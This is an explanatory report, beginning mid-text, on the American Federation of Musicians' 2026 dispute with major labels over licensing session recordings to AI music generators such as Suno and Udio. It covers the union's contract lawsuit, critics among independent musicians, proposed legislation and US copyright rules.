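The union's leverage is mainly over the labels, which still need musicians to play on new records. The AFM used this leverage in 1942, when it stopped its members from recording. It could have less leverage now if producers can generate some of the parts they would once have hired musicians to play. The October campaign also tries to embarrass companies publicly, which may help, particularly with those that advertise their respect for artists.

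The Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition that includes the AFM, suggests that musicians also have leverage because AI companies need a constant supply of new human work. Without it, the coalition warns, AI models would have to train on AI output and would eventually "collapse", or badly deteriorate in quality. The union branch magazine *Allegro* reprinted this argument in *"Stealing Isn't Innovation" campaign launches* (2026). This need would give musicians some power over future recordings, but a developer that already has millions of human recordings is a long way from having only synthetic ones.

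### Objections and the union's replies

A company that joins the SRLA also takes on the agreements behind the musicians' funds, according to the American Federation of Musicians. It therefore knows from the start that it will owe money after the session. The union can cite these terms if a label objects that it has already paid the players a session fee.

Warner's lawyers have quoted another example from the AFM's website, according to Complete Music Update's *Warner Music insists ‘new use’ clause in union agreement doesn’t mean musicians* (2026). In that example, if an advertiser uses an existing record, the musicians should get what they would have earned by recording an advertisement. The union argues that AI training is also a use nobody anticipated when the musicians played.

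The comparison supports the principle of paying musicians again, but it does not show how much to pay them. An advertiser that uses an old record saves the cost of hiring players, so a session fee is a sensible measure of what it owes the musicians on that record. Training a generator on one track among millions does not replace any particular session. Any replacement happens later, when someone uses the generator instead of hiring a band, and by then it is hard to tell whose recorded playing contributed to the output.

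Defenders of AI training also compare it to the way musicians learn. A young guitarist who copies solos from records owes the original players nothing, even if she later competes with them for work. Suno's chief executive made a related argument in 2024, saying the company's technology was "designed to generate completely new outputs", as quoted in Manatt's *Major Labels File Suit Against AI Music Start-Ups for Unlicensed Training*. The AFM replies in its complaint that a person hears one recording at a time, while software can collect and process millions at machine speed. Scale does change the effect on other musicians, since one new guitarist can take only so many jobs, but it does not settle whether learning from a record is a use that requires payment.

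The labels are in a weak position to raise this objection. They told two courts that developers need permission to train on their recordings, and they now sell that permission. Their dispute with the AFM is therefore about who should share the money.

Individual consent is harder to defend, because if every player had a veto, a single refusal would keep the track out of every licence. A record with an orchestra may have 30 players. If each independently had a 95 per cent chance of agreeing, all 30 would agree only about 21 per cent of the time. A label would also have to find them or their heirs. Knowledge Ecology International, a non-profit that works on intellectual property, told the US Copyright Office that it hoped any consent rule would be opt-out, and warned that even this might be difficult to enforce.

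The Human Artistry Campaign replies that developers have already signed many content licences, so licensing is practical. But the labels could sign theirs quickly because they did not ask every session player. The coalition's demand that creators keep a right to opt out of training altogether is more workable than asking each player first. Under that rule, the 30-player recording would stay available unless somebody objected. The union could also approve a licence for all its members and negotiate a way for individuals to opt out. Either arrangement would give up the strongest version of the consent demand, under which a label may not license a recording until every player agrees.

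### Who supports the union

The American Federation of Musicians (AFM) has courted other entertainment unions since the spring. It expected the actors' and writers' unions, the stage and film technicians' union IATSE, and the Teamsters at the March rally. Elsila lists among those who came Al Vincent Jr., executive director of the stage actors' union Actors' Equity; Sasha Stewart, secretary-treasurer of the Writers Guild of America East; and Allen Fogle, president of the RMA, a recording musicians' group. Their presence shows goodwill but does not commit their unions to the AFM's terms.

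The guitarist Marc Ribot attended with allies from the Music Workers Alliance, an advocacy group for independent musicians. Duke University's *Musicians Marc Ribot and Tift Merritt Join to Discuss the Growing Tension* describes a discussion with the singer-songwriter Tift Merritt in which he explained his position in more detail. Ribot had used AI but stressed that "what I put into AI was my own tracks", and he considered it exploitation to use systems trained on other musicians' work without consent. Merritt said artists had to be "at the table" with technology companies. Like the AFM, both accept the technology on conditions.

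Much of the wider support comes as criticism of AI companies, not of the labels. Moiya McTier, the Human Artistry Campaign's senior adviser, has accused AI companies of theft and recommends licensing. The AFM's dispute is with labels that have already turned to licensing. In March 2025, the union, SAG-AFTRA and IATSE filed joint comments on US AI policy with the labels' trade body, the RIAA, titled *Comments on the Request for Information* (2025). The union and the labels can agree that developers should pay for music and still disagree about how much of that money should reach the musicians.

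A different group, the European Music Managers Alliance and its co-signatories, wrote the open letter of June 2026, which did criticise the labels. They wrote on behalf of "artists, songwriters and their representatives", so they support meaningful consent but do not address session players' pay. The AFM says on its campaign site that it is working with unions "worldwide", but the home page names none of them, not even the International Federation of Musicians (FIM), the global body for musicians' unions.

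## Musicians and artists' groups who want something different

The SRLA usually doesn't cover a band that pays for its own record and releases it through a service such as DistroKid or TuneCore, so the band would gain little directly even if the AFM won all its demands.

### Independent musicians and the AFM

In December 2025, a month before the SRLA talks opened, a group of independent musicians petitioned the AFM to bargain for them too. Ray's *We Need a Union* lists two outside sponsors, the Music Workers Alliance and a musicians' organisation in Austin, Texas. It also lists a network of AFM members and the Indie Musicians Caucus, which operates inside the AFM, so many of the union's critics are also members.

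The petitioners wanted the AFM to make three demands of the major labels:

- No label may license its catalogue for training generative AI without the consent of the musicians who created it.
- The majors must provide portable benefits, such as health insurance that stays with a musician from job to job, for everyone who plays on the independent labels they distribute.
- The new contract must end on 30 April 2028, the day before the United Auto Workers, the car workers' union, wants unions to take action together, possibly in a general strike.

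The AFM has since adopted something close to the first demand. The second is much harder to win, because a major label that only distributes a record did not hire the musicians who played on it and can say that their benefits are someone else's responsibility. The third would result in a short contract, which would give musicians an early chance to revise any AI terms but would give the labels the same chance.

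The petitioners also asked for a voice in the talks and wanted those talks open to all AFM members without non-disclosure agreements. They said that if the AFM would not represent independents, it should give up its exclusive claim to their work and let them organise themselves. The AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions, recognises only the AFM as the musicians' union. According to Ray, the AFM can fine, expel or blacklist members who join a rival.

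Moderelli (2025) reported in *Independent Musicians Submit “We Need a Union” Petition* that the musicians Joe Russo, John Medeski and Marc Ribot publicly backed the petition. Russo said independent musicians had gone "far too long" without a real union on their side. The organisers called a rally for 15 December outside the AFM's New York headquarters. They said they would form a separate union only if the AFM did not intend to meet their demands.

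The petitioners complained that the "elites" who run the AFM's recording negotiations did not believe AI affected them. That complaint is now outdated, because the union has since made AI a priority in the talks and sued two of the labels. Their complaint about coverage still applies. By their account, only "several thousand" musicians regularly record for the majors under AFM contracts.

The AFM does not appear to have answered the petition publicly. The closest it has come was in April 2026, when it recognised the Freelance Musicians Association as a player conference, a body that represents one part of the membership at the union's convention. In AFM's *IEB Recognizes FMA as Official Player Conference* (2026), union president Tino Gagliardi called freelancers "the backbone of our Federation". Recognition gives freelancers a say in union policy, but it does not open the SRLA talks or require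 labels to pay for health insurance.

The American Federation of Musicians said before its March rally that the concerns of all working musicians, including "independent creators", were driving its negotiating strategy. But the better benefits it described would come through the SRLA, so they would go to people who work under that agreement.

Haines suggests also helping independents through the AFM's simpler contracts for smaller jobs, such as adding a part to a single song or making a limited pressing. Her branch is also planning a freelance organising committee and rights training that non-members can attend. These measures could gradually bring more independent work under union contracts, but only if bands choose to use them. The petitioners want the majors to pay for benefits without waiting for that to happen.

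### Keeping AI tracks off streaming services

United Musicians and Allied Workers, or UMAW, objects to AI music more broadly. Musicians founded the group in 2020, when the pandemic had stopped touring, according to No Depression's *Roots Musicians Are Mobilizing With a New Wave of Unions* (2023). On 12 October 2026, eight days before the AFM launched its campaign, UMAW called on everyone in the industry who handles AI music to label it, and on streaming platforms to reject it. It also asked Congress to make the platforms pay human recording artists directly.

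The AFM's approach would pay musicians when a label licenses their recordings for AI training, and would leave the AI-generated music on sale. A guitarist's payments might then grow as the AI generator became more popular, even while its tracks competed with hers. Warner's chief executive made a similar case for licensing in Axios' *Warner Music CEO says "creation-based" revenue for artists and songwriters* (2026), saying that artists and songwriters would share in Suno's subscription revenue and that this income would grow as Spotify and others launched AI services.

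Under UMAW's approach, the guitarist would get no licence fee, but AI tracks would not compete with hers for streaming royalties, and nobody would have to work out how much her playing had contributed to a model. However, banning AI tracks from streaming platforms would not stop an AI company from training on her recordings, or an advertiser from using a generated track instead of hiring her.

A label could in principle charge AI companies for training on its recordings while platforms refused to carry the output. Universal's closed AI services come close to this, though they probably reduce its licence income.

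UMAW would also need a clearer definition of what platforms should reject. It describes generative AI music as "fully created by AI systems trained, without consent, on preexisting work". Taken literally, this excludes a song with a human singer and a generated backing band, even though such a track could take work from session players. It is also unclear whether the definition covers music from a model trained under a label's licence but without the musicians' agreement. UMAW acknowledges on the statement's sign-on page that the definition is "a moving target".

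Representative Rashida Tlaib introduced the *Living Wage for Musicians Act of 2025* in the U.S. Congress on 30 September 2025. The bill would require streaming services to add 50 per cent to the price of each subscription, with a minimum of $4 and a maximum of $10 a month. They would also pay 10 per cent of their other streaming revenue, such as advertising income. The money would go to musicians through a new fund rather than through the labels.

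Featured artists would get 90 per cent of the fund. Session musicians and backing singers would get the other 10 per cent, through a fund named after the AFM and SAG-AFTRA. A listener with a $12 subscription would pay $6 more, of which $5.40 would go to featured artists and 60 cents to the other performers. Featured artists would divide their share according to streams, but only the first million streams of each recording would count each month, so a hit with 20 million streams would earn no more from the fund than a song with one million.

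Session players would qualify whether or not they had worked under the SRLA, so the bill would cover many of the people the "We Need a Union" petitioners say the AFM has neglected. But it would pay for streams and not for AI training, so a drummer whose old recordings helped train Suno would get nothing from it for that use.

The bill would protect the new fund from AI tracks even if platforms kept hosting them, because only streams of music by registered human artists would count. However, the bill says "fully generative artificial intelligence" cannot be an artist but does not expressly exclude recordings made with AI, so someone who generated songs and released them under their own name might try to claim a share.

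The bill would not require platforms to label or reject AI music, so UMAW would have to win those demands some other way. Raising subscription prices by half could also lead some listeners to cancel, which would reduce the royalties musicians receive now. But the fee would probably raise far more for musicians than a ban on AI tracks, which so far draw few streams.

### Featured artists, songwriters and managers

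Featured artists complain that labels treat their individual contracts as permission for AI uses they never agreed to. The European Music Managers Alliance coordinated an open letter about this on 22 June 2026. The letter initially had 31 signatories and now has 37, including the British and Finnish musicians' unions.

The signatories object to letters in which major labels and publishers tell artists and songwriters that they will be opted in to AI uses by default. Some of these letters said the companies had already included the recipients' work in AI deals, according to The Line of Best Fit's *Global coalition demands consent in music industry AI agreements* (2026). The signatories also object to AI clauses in the standard terms of new contracts. Billboard found clauses permitting AI training in record contracts, particularly in Germany and France, according to Music Business Worldwide's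 *Irving Azoff’s Music Artists Coalition among 31 groups warning against misuse*. A new artist who refuses such a clause may lose the record deal.

The signatories want companies to get active consent for each specific purpose. Consent would have a time limit, artists could withdraw it, and those who refused would face no penalty. Companies would also have to state what percentage of the revenue goes to the creator, the label and the AI company. These terms are stricter than the AFM's public demand for consent, which does not specify whether silence counts as consent. Withdrawal would be hard to carry out, though, once a model has trained on a recording.

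The signatories argue that artists and songwriters still hold many of the rights that AI deals require. These include moral rights, such as the right to object to distortions of their work, and neighbouring rights, which performers in many countries hold in their performances. Annabella Coldrick, chief executive of the Music Managers Forum in Britain, said that managers had stood with the industry against unauthorised AI training and now wanted "the same courtesy" from labels and publishers. "These rights are not yours to sell," she told them. The argument is stronger in some countries than in others, and it helps an American session player much less than a European featured artist.

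The letter's signatories also want AI companies to approach artists directly or through their managers. That suits a well-known singer with a manager and a lawyer, but few session players have either. Four days later, a group of Nordic performers' unions and organisations addressed session players' position in SAMI's *Nordic Music Performers Challenge Record Labels’ AI Partnerships* (2026). They said these musicians have typically signed nothing that would let a label represent them in AI licensing, and rejected any label's claim to do so. They called collective agreements the "most legitimate and sustainable framework" for sharing the income. The general secretary of the International Federation of Musicians signed in support.

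SAMI and the other Nordic groups point out that Universal was asking performers for new AI permissions after it had already made deals with Udio and Spotify. They take this as evidence that the older contracts did not allow such uses. This is suggestive but not conclusive, because a company may ask for explicit permission to avoid a dispute even if it believes its existing contracts cover the use.

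### Musicians who welcome licensed AI

Some musicians are glad to let AI systems use their work if they can choose the terms. In 2023, the singer and producer Grimes invited people to make AI songs with her voice in return for half the royalties. Herrera (2026) reported in *Grimes says AI can make music* that she still sees a place for the technology but thinks humans must still tell the story. Her arrangement works because fans want to use her voice, so a session violinist who made the same offer might find no takers.

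Independent artists are getting similar choices through their distributors. Hypebot's *Believe, TuneCore Artists Can Opt Into Spotify’s AI Remix Tool* (2026) reported in October that artists who use Believe or TuneCore could opt in to Spotify's planned tool and earn royalties from fans' covers and remixes. Spotify planned to launch the tool in early 2027 and was considering charging $4 to $5 a month, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Spotify plans Q1 2027 launch for AI covers and remixes tool* (2026).

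A deal between the AI company Sonilo and the distributor Symphonic promises to pay independent artists for the use of their music in AI training. Hypebot's *AI Companies Want Independent Music. This Time, They're Asking Permission* (2026) cautions that questions remain about royalties, consent and creative control.

An independent artist who owns her recordings can accept or refuse such an offer without a label. But she may have hired a drummer and a bassist, and her consent does not mean that they agree. Independent licensing can therefore leave session players in the same position as the major labels' deals do.

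The Artist Rights Alliance, a musician-led group that signed the June letter, supports licensing as a way to prevent what it called the "mass destruction of art and culture". In a news report carried by LexisNexis, it called Universal's settlement with Udio a positive step but asked whether independent artists, session musicians and songwriters would have enough protection.

Even critics of AI companies find some uses for the technology. Ribot has cleaned up recorded tracks with it, according to Duke University.

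### Where these groups part from the AFM

The AFM and its independent critics both want musicians to have a say over AI training, but they disagree about who should benefit from the Sound Recording Labor Agreement (SRLA) and who should help decide its terms. During the union's earlier talks with the film and television studios, the Indie Musicians Caucus warned that it would vote against any contract that made members "dig our own graves" by training their AI replacements without consent, compensation or credit. Only musicians who had worked under the studios' contract could vote on the caucus's response. If voting on the SRLA is similarly limited to people who work under it, most independents will have no vote on AI terms that could affect the whole market.

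UMAW differs from the AFM most clearly on whether payment makes AI music acceptable. The AFM would accept a model trained on its members' work if they had agreed and received credit and a fair share. UMAW would keep a model's tracks off streaming platforms even if everyone involved had been paid, at least if the musicians had not consented. The June letter's signatories are closer to the AFM because they accept AI uses that artists have freely agreed to.

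Union contracts can do less for independent musicians because most of them work for themselves. Kevin Erickson, director of the Future of Music Coalition, told No Depression that antitrust law prevents independent contractors from setting prices or making demands together unless they have a labour exemption. So even if the AFM stepped aside, a new union for independents might not be able to bargain with Spotify or Suno.

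The Protect Working Musicians Act would let small independent musicians negotiate together with streaming platforms and AI developers. *Congresswoman Ross Introduces Legislation to Support Independent Musicians* (Office of Congresswoman Deborah Ross, 2026) lists the AFM, UMAW, the Music Workers Alliance and the Music Artists Coalition among the bill's supporters. The AFM therefore backs legislation as well as bargaining, and its critics agree with it on this bill.

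Eanes (2026) reported for Axios that Ross admitted the bill was unlikely to pass in 2026 but hoped for more support if Democrats won the House. CDM (2026), a music technology site, said much the same about Tlaib's bill, which had stalled in committee. Democrats then won both houses in November, according to WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (November 2026). Any bill not passed before the new Congress begins in January 2027 will have to be reintroduced, and President Trump could veto it. A new SRLA needs only the labels and the union's members to agree, so it could help session musicians sooner, but most independents would still have no contract.

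## Whether the present contract already requires payment

If the AFM is right about its members' existing contract, session musicians may not have to wait for Congress or a new SRLA to be paid. In its lawsuit against Universal and two Warner labels, the union argues that when the companies signed with Udio and Suno in late 2025, before the contract expired, they became obliged to pay the players and to tell the union which recordings they were licensing. The companies reply that the SRLA sets no price for AI training and so requires no payment. Most of the argument concerns a single paragraph, Article 21(a).

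### One claim in federal court

The American Federation of Musicians (AFM) filed the case, No. 1:26-cv-04760, on 5 June 2026 in the federal court for the Southern District of New York, where Judge Edgardo Ramos is hearing it. Its only claim is breach of a labour contract, brought under Section 301 of the Labor Management Relations Act, which lets unions and employers enforce their agreements in court. The union wants a jury to set the damages and has not named a sum.

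Unions often take such disputes to a private arbitrator, but the SRLA has no arbitration procedure, as Warner Music Group (2026) noted in a letter to the judge on 10 July. Under the contract, the two sides meet each October to discuss disagreements over its meaning, but neither has to change its position. The American Federation of Musicians and Employers' Pension Fund (2015) also sued Atlantic, Hollywood Records, Sony, Universal and Warner in this court in August 2015.

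The American Federation of Musicians' *Complaint and Jury Trial Demand* at first named Warner's parent company, Warner Music Group Corp., as a defendant. Warner objected that the parent was a holding company that had not signed the SRLA and held no licence with Suno or Udio. On 24 July the union amended its complaint to sue Warner Records and Atlantic instead. The change removed one of Warner's defences but left the claim the same.

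Universal asked the judge to dismiss the case on 5 August, and the two Warner labels did the same on 14 August. The AFM filed its opposition on 4 September, and the last written arguments were due on 11 September, according to Music Business Worldwide. On a motion to dismiss, a judge assumes the facts in the complaint are true and asks whether they would amount to a breach, so the labels must show that the contract required nothing of them even if the union has its facts right.

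### How Article 21 works

Warner's lawyers referred the judge to the 2017–2020 edition of the SRLA for the contract's wording. The parties amended the agreement in 2023, so some figures may have changed, but the AFM's complaint quotes Article 21(a) in the same words.

Article 21(a) applies when a label uses a record "for a purpose not covered by this Agreement". The SRLA covers the making and sale of records, including downloads and streams, so it does not cover using a record in a film or an advertisement. The record must also have been made at a session held under an SRLA since January 1954. "Rock Around the Clock", one of the songs the labels accused Suno of imitating, narrowly meets the date requirement because Bill Haley recorded it in April 1954.

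The label then owes the musicians who worked on the recording what they would have earned if they had made it for the new purpose. That amount comes from "the AFM agreement that would then be effective", meaning whichever of the union's other contracts covers that kind of work. The payment includes pension contributions but not health contributions. Before the new use begins, the label must also tell the union which records it is using and what for, on a standard form called Exhibit F.

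For some common licences, the parties have replaced this calculation with fixed terms, mostly percentages of what the label earns. These terms are in paragraphs (b) to (g), and paragraph (h) adds rules on payment and reporting. The main ones in the 2017–2020 edition are:

| Licensed use | New-use payment |
|---|---|
| Video game, flat fee under $30,000 | 3% of the fee |
| Video game, flat fee of $30,000 or more | $198 to each musician without a royalty deal, plus any extras and pension |
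| Consumer products, online programmes and consumers' internet videos | 3% of licence revenue |
| Television or film in the US or Canada, fee of $7,500 or less | 7% of licence revenue or $165, whichever is greater, plus pension |
| Mobile apps | 3% of licence revenue |
| Private videos and business presentations, fee of $2,500 or less | 3% of licence revenue |
| Advertisements made and shown only abroad | 4% of licence revenue, between $150 and $3,500 |
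| Television and film made and shown only abroad | 3% of licence revenue, between $100 and $3,500 |

Most of the percentage money goes into the musicians' funds rather than directly to the players on the licensed track, partly to avoid the work of identifying them. AI training is not on the list, so the union relies on the general rule in Article 21(a).

### From an advertisement to an AI model

Suppose a label licenses a 1975 soul record featuring ten session players for an American car advertisement. The players made the record under the SRLA after January 1954, and an advertisement is not a record, so Article 21(a) applies. The AFM has a separate agreement for advertising sessions. The players should therefore receive money "as if they were called to perform a commercial recording session", in the words of the union's website, which Complete Music Update quotes.

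If such a session paid each player $200, an invented figure, the label would owe the ten players $2,000 plus pension contributions. It would owe the same whether it charged the car company $20,000 or $200,000. On Exhibit F, it would tick the box for a "commercial announcement" and name the car.

The same record would still be recent enough if the label licensed it to Suno for training, and both sides agree that this purpose falls outside the SRLA. The union says so in its complaint, and Warner quotes that sentence against the union. The calculation stops at the next step because the AFM has no agreement for sessions that produce AI training data, so there is no session rate to apply. The label could still complete most of Exhibit F, which has a box marked "Other" and space to describe the project.

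Article 21(a) refers to a label "using" a record, and in this example Suno, rather than the label, does the training. This distinction would help the labels little, since the fixed terms that follow treat licences to game makers and app developers as new uses.

### What a missing rate means

Universal's lawyers argued that "a payment measured by an agreement that does not exist" amounts to nothing, according to Music Business Worldwide's *UMG asks court to dismiss US musicians’ union lawsuit over Udio AI*. Warner likewise told the judge that Article 21 "merely points to other agreements" and creates no rights of its own. The wording partly supports the labels, because a formula based on "the AFM agreement" for the new purpose seems to assume that such an agreement exists. The parties could also have set a price without relying on another agreement, as they did for mobile apps.

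Complete Music Update reported that the AFM told the judge the clause "applies to all new uses", with or without an existing rate. The union called the labels' reading "nonsensical" given how quickly technology changes. A new technology often arrives before anyone has negotiated a rate for it, so the labels' reading would weaken musicians' protection when they most need it. A label could also license recordings for a new purpose, put off agreeing a rate and owe nothing in the meantime.

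The union says the clause dates from a 1999 bargain in which the labels gained the freedom to reuse recordings for purposes nobody yet knew about, and agreed in return to compensate the musicians. It accuses the labels of now trying to keep that freedom without paying for it.

Article 26 of the contract also fits the union's account. It gives the label ownership of the recordings and the right to exploit them in all media, "whether now known or hereafter invented". Warner stresses that Suno and Udio did not exist when the parties signed the present SRLA in March 2023, so nobody could have set a price for them. But the labels' rights under Article 26 cover media invented later, and the bargain would be lopsided if the musicians' right to payment did not. Records of the 1999 talks might show whether the labels accepted the exchange the union describes.

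The labels could also cite two letters from the contract's history as evidence that a new technology calls for new bargaining. In a side letter to the 2006–2009 agreement, the parties promised to discuss how to pay musicians for satellite radio. If they disagreed over other new kinds of digital distribution, either side could call a joint meeting, and after 90 days without a deal each could use its rights under federal labour law. In the other letter, they left payment for future music-video technology to later SRLA talks. The union could answer that the parties wrote such letters when they wanted to postpone a question, and that the SRLA, as Warner itself says, does not address AI licensing.

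Video games are a closer precedent. Warner's lawyer told the judge that the terms for games and foreign licences were set after the parties disputed whether any AFM agreement applied to them and resolved the question "at the bargaining table". The lawyer called that dispute "dissimilar" to this one. The AFM argues that the earlier dispute shows the parties treated the reach of existing union terms as an open question before they bargained over specific rates.

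A 2011 letter attached to the contract helps the union a little. In it, the AFM waived its past claims to new-use payments for games, consumer products and new media "under Article 21 of the SRLA or on any other basis". The labels evidently thought the waiver worth having, but that is weak evidence that the claims were valid, because companies often seek releases from claims they expect to defeat.

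Warner also argues that a judge who set an AI rate would be doing the negotiators' job. It cites several decisions that say courts should not impose terms on unions and employers, including a 1976 ruling in a dispute between a bartenders' union and the hotel and restaurant company Howard Johnson. The AFM replies that it wants the judge to "enforce what the parties wrote".

Warner's argument is stronger against damages than against the claim as a whole. A judge could declare that the labels owed musicians something without setting an amount, but a jury would need a way to calculate the award. American courts sometimes supply a reasonable price when a contract clearly calls for payment but omits the amount. Here, however, the parties agreed on a method for calculating payment, and that method produces no figure for AI training.

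Warner argues that the musicians have no standing to sue because they have suffered no injury. That argument works only if the contract entitles them to nothing, which is the question in dispute. Warner also objects that the union identifies no musician entitled to a specific sum, but the union can hardly do so while the labels will not tell it which recordings they licensed.

Article 21(a) is also a poor basis for claiming the settlement money, because it concerns a label's own use of a record, and Suno and Udio originally copied the records without the labels' permission. Warner says that no AFM agreement gives musicians part of a litigation settlement. The union's best answer is its allegation that the settlements also retroactively licensed the training. If they did, part of the settlement money would be a licence fee.

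### Rates the union could borrow

The AFM has suggested using existing rates if the judge decides that Article 21(a) requires a rate. Music from an AI generator may end up on a streaming service or in a video, and union agreements already set terms for both. But under those terms musicians receive payment for recordings they played on, and a drummer whose record helped train the model did not play on the new song. Udio's closed service would also keep its songs off streaming platforms. Finally, this approach would set a price for the generator's output but not for training.

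The SRLA's sampling terms fit some AI products better. The AFM says they apply when someone encodes part of a recording into a computer for playback in another song. Remixing a song in Starstruck, Udio's planned app, might involve this, and the label would then owe the Special Payments Fund $400 for the first sample. The terms are harder to apply to training, because a generator can imitate a part without replaying it.

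It is also unclear what the label would count as a sample. The union alleges that the deals include thousands of recordings made under the SRLA. If each licensed recording counted as one sample, at $400 each, 5,000 recordings would cost $2 million. If the label owed $400 for every song that users generate, the bill would far exceed what users pay.

Starstruck might also fall under the SRLA's terms for mobile apps, though the union does not argue this in its complaint. The 2017–2020 edition defines these apps broadly, excluding only music players and similar programs. The parties set the app terms to expire in January 2020, but Warner's July letter still lists mobile applications among the uses for which the SRLA provides payment. If those terms remain in force, the union could argue that a phone app that reworks particular recordings is a licensed use with a 3 per cent rate. The labels could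 reply that the app delivers new audio and does not contain the recordings. Even if the union won, the money would go to the musicians' funds, and the many other recordings used to train Udio's model would probably earn nothing.

These suggestions also create a problem for the union, because Article 21(a) applies only to purposes outside the SRLA, while the streaming, sampling and app terms are all part of the SRLA. This does not defeat the case, since a plaintiff may make alternative arguments, but the union will eventually have to explain which parts of an AI service fall under which terms.

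The AFM does not yet have to prove that the contract requires payment. It argues that Article 21(a) is "reasonably susceptible to more than one interpretation" and that the case should proceed if its own reading is plausible. When a contract is ambiguous, courts generally consider evidence of what the parties meant, and that evidence comes after the motion to dismiss. The labels' reading of the payment formula is more natural. However, the clause opens with broad language about any purpose the SRLA does not cover, and the drafters do not seem to have considered a purpose without an AFM agreement of its own. The union therefore has a reasonable chance of defeating the motion to dismiss, though it might struggle to win damages later.

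### The duty to tell the union

The union has a stronger case on notice, because a label can report a licence's details without knowing the right price. Warner says a label has to file Exhibit F only for a new use for which another AFM agreement sets a price. It argues that it would be absurd to make labels report "every licensing arrangement, covered or not". The AFM says that notice is a separate duty and that, on the labels' reading, a company could escape liability by never filing the form.

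Article 24 of the 2017–2020 edition already requires something close to the result Warner calls absurd. When a label sells, leases or licenses a record made under an SRLA since January 1954, it must report the recording, the intended use, the date and the licensee's contact details within 60 days. The article exempts some transfers from one record to another, but not uses without a rate. Exhibit F cites both Article 21 and Article 24.

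The union's amended complaint relies on Article 21 and does not mention Article 24 or Article 6, which requires labels to respond promptly to reasonable union requests for information about how they are carrying out the contract. Both omitted articles would help the union argue that it is entitled to a list of the licensed recordings.

Under Article 24, an inadvertent failure to report is not a breach if the label corrects it promptly after the union or one of the musicians' funds points it out. But Universal and Warner have known about the union's complaint since June, so they would struggle to call a continued failure inadvertent.

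The same article lets a label pass its obligations to a licensee that agrees in writing to take them on. If Suno or Udio signed such an agreement, it would owe any new-use payment in the label's place. Otherwise, the label remains liable for whatever Article 21 requires.

### The July hearing

Judge Ramos heard from both sides on 21 July, before the labels filed their motions. Music Business Worldwide reported that the union's lawyer, Eyad Asad, conceded that the SRLA sets no price for AI training and that no other AFM agreement covers it. The union therefore needs the judge to apply a rate set for another use, or to find that the labels must pay even without a set rate.

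Ramos asked why the labels should not pay, a question the AFM later quoted in its brief. He also asked why AI training was "any different" from rap sampling, which he said had become a new use that unions, artists and labels eventually settled through negotiation.

The comparison with sampling supports the labels' view that negotiators should set the price. It helps them less on whether they owe anything for licences they signed before a negotiated settlement. The union has since used the history of sampling too, offering the negotiated sampling rate as a guide to what AI use should cost.

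Universal accepted at the hearing that it must negotiate over what musicians receive, but a company can negotiate without ever reaching a deal. Warner's letter quotes a ruling that the government cannot compel the parties "to agree on specific terms". Still, having accepted that duty at the hearing, Universal would find it awkward to tell the union in negotiations that musicians should get nothing.

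Ramos encouraged the two sides to keep bargaining and paused discovery, the stage at which each side must hand over documents. The union therefore cannot use the lawsuit to obtain copies of the licences while it negotiates over the income from them.

### What a ruling would settle

If Ramos dismisses the whole case, he will have decided that the present SRLA, at least as the union has presented it, requires neither payment nor notice for the Udio and Suno licences. The question of whether a label may permit training on a performance without the player's consent would remain open, because the union has not asked him to decide it. The AFM could appeal, or ask to amend its complaint again to add Article 24. It could also keep seeking an AI rate in the contract talks, but without the threat of damages.

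He could instead dismiss the payment claim and let the notice claim continue. If the union then won, musicians would get no money directly, but the labels would have to identify the recordings they licensed. The AFM could then see how many of its members' performances the deals include, which would help its negotiators judge what to ask for.

If Ramos refuses to dismiss the case, he will have found only that the union's reading of the contract is plausible enough to pursue, and the musicians will not yet have won any money. Discovery could then resume, and the labels might have to show the union's lawyers the licence terms, probably under a confidentiality order. Warner asked to avoid this in July, describing the negotiations and terms as sensitive. The prospect of disclosure could put more pressure on the labels than the ruling.

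A final victory for the union would still cover only three companies' deals with two AI services, and only recordings made under the SRLA since January 1954. Sony is not a defendant, but it would find it hard to ignore a ruling on a clause in its own contract with the union. The jury would also have to decide on an amount. Nobody would gain a right to refuse AI training.

The contract talks could end the case before any of this happens. When the parties agreed terms for video games in 2011, the AFM gave up most of its earlier claims against the labels for those licences. In 2017 it did the same for past claims over games, apps, foreign licences and several low-fee uses, but kept the right to collect from the licensees. If the labels ask for a similar release on AI, the AFM will have to decide whether to give up its claim to money from the first licences in exchange for a rate on future ones.

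## Who has the right to permit training on a performance

Under US law, the label controls copying of the recording, while performers keep a separate and narrower right over commercial use of their identity. A musician therefore could not keep a recording out of an AI model even if the AFM won in court. AI companies argue that training is fair use, which would mean they do not need the label's permission either.

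### How a label comes to own a performance

US copyright law can treat the musicians on a recording as its authors, along with the producer. Session players on a major-label record have no claim to authorship, because they work as the label's employees.

A label could not safely get the same result by writing "work for hire" into a freelancer's contract. The Copyright Act lists the kinds of commissioned work that qualify, and sound recordings are not on the list. Congress added them in 1999 and removed them the next year after recording artists objected. A label can instead have a freelancer sign over her rights, but she can usually cancel that transfer after 35 years, which an employee cannot do because her employer owns the rights from the start.

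A drummer who plays on a friend's record without any paperwork may have a better copyright claim than a union member on a major-label session, because he might be a co-owner. Even a co-owner could not block a training licence, however, because any co-owner of a US copyright may grant a non-exclusive licence without the others' agreement. The drummer could only demand his share of the proceeds.

A developer has to copy a recording to train on it, so copyright law requires permission from the label and the song's publisher, but not from the players, unless a defence such as fair use applies. American performers also have no general equivalent of the moral rights that the signatories of the June letter cited.

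### Why a sound-alike is legal

Section 114(b) of the Copyright Act limits a label's control to the actual sounds on its recording. Anyone may make a new recording that imitates those sounds, however closely. A band that re-records "Johnny B. Goode" note for note, down to Chuck Berry's guitar tone, needs a licence for the song but not for the original recording.

The rule also helps AI companies. If Suno generates a string part in the style of a particular session but reuses none of the recorded sound, the result does not infringe the label's copyright in the recording. Universal and Sony are therefore suing Suno over the copies it made for training. According to Music Business Worldwide's *Judge clears UMG and Sony to accuse Suno of pirating YouTube*, they do not currently allege that Suno's outputs infringe, unless discovery shows that the outputs "recapture" parts of their recordings.

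The country musician Tony Justice has gone further, claiming in a proposed class action that Suno's outputs are unauthorised adaptations of his recordings. Whittaker's *Suno AI Lawsuit Update* (2025) explains that Suno relies on Section 114(b) and says it never reuses recorded audio. On 20 August 2026, Judge F. Dennis Saylor IV, who is also hearing Universal and Sony's case, let the claim proceed. MLex's *Suno narrows AI music claims in US* (2026) quotes him as saying that a plaintiff does not always have to produce the infringing output this early. Justice will probably have to show later that some of his recorded sound survives in Suno's outputs.

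Under this rule, copyright does not protect a session violinist's way of playing. Even before AI, a producer could hire another violinist to copy her part, but that violinist would have earned a session fee.

### What a label's licence leaves out

The Trichordist, a blog, argues on the musicians' behalf that "a copyright license is not a license of personal identity." It relies on the right of publicity, which lets people control commercial use of their name, voice or likeness. This right comes mostly from state law, so its scope varies, and a label does not acquire it merely by owning a recording.
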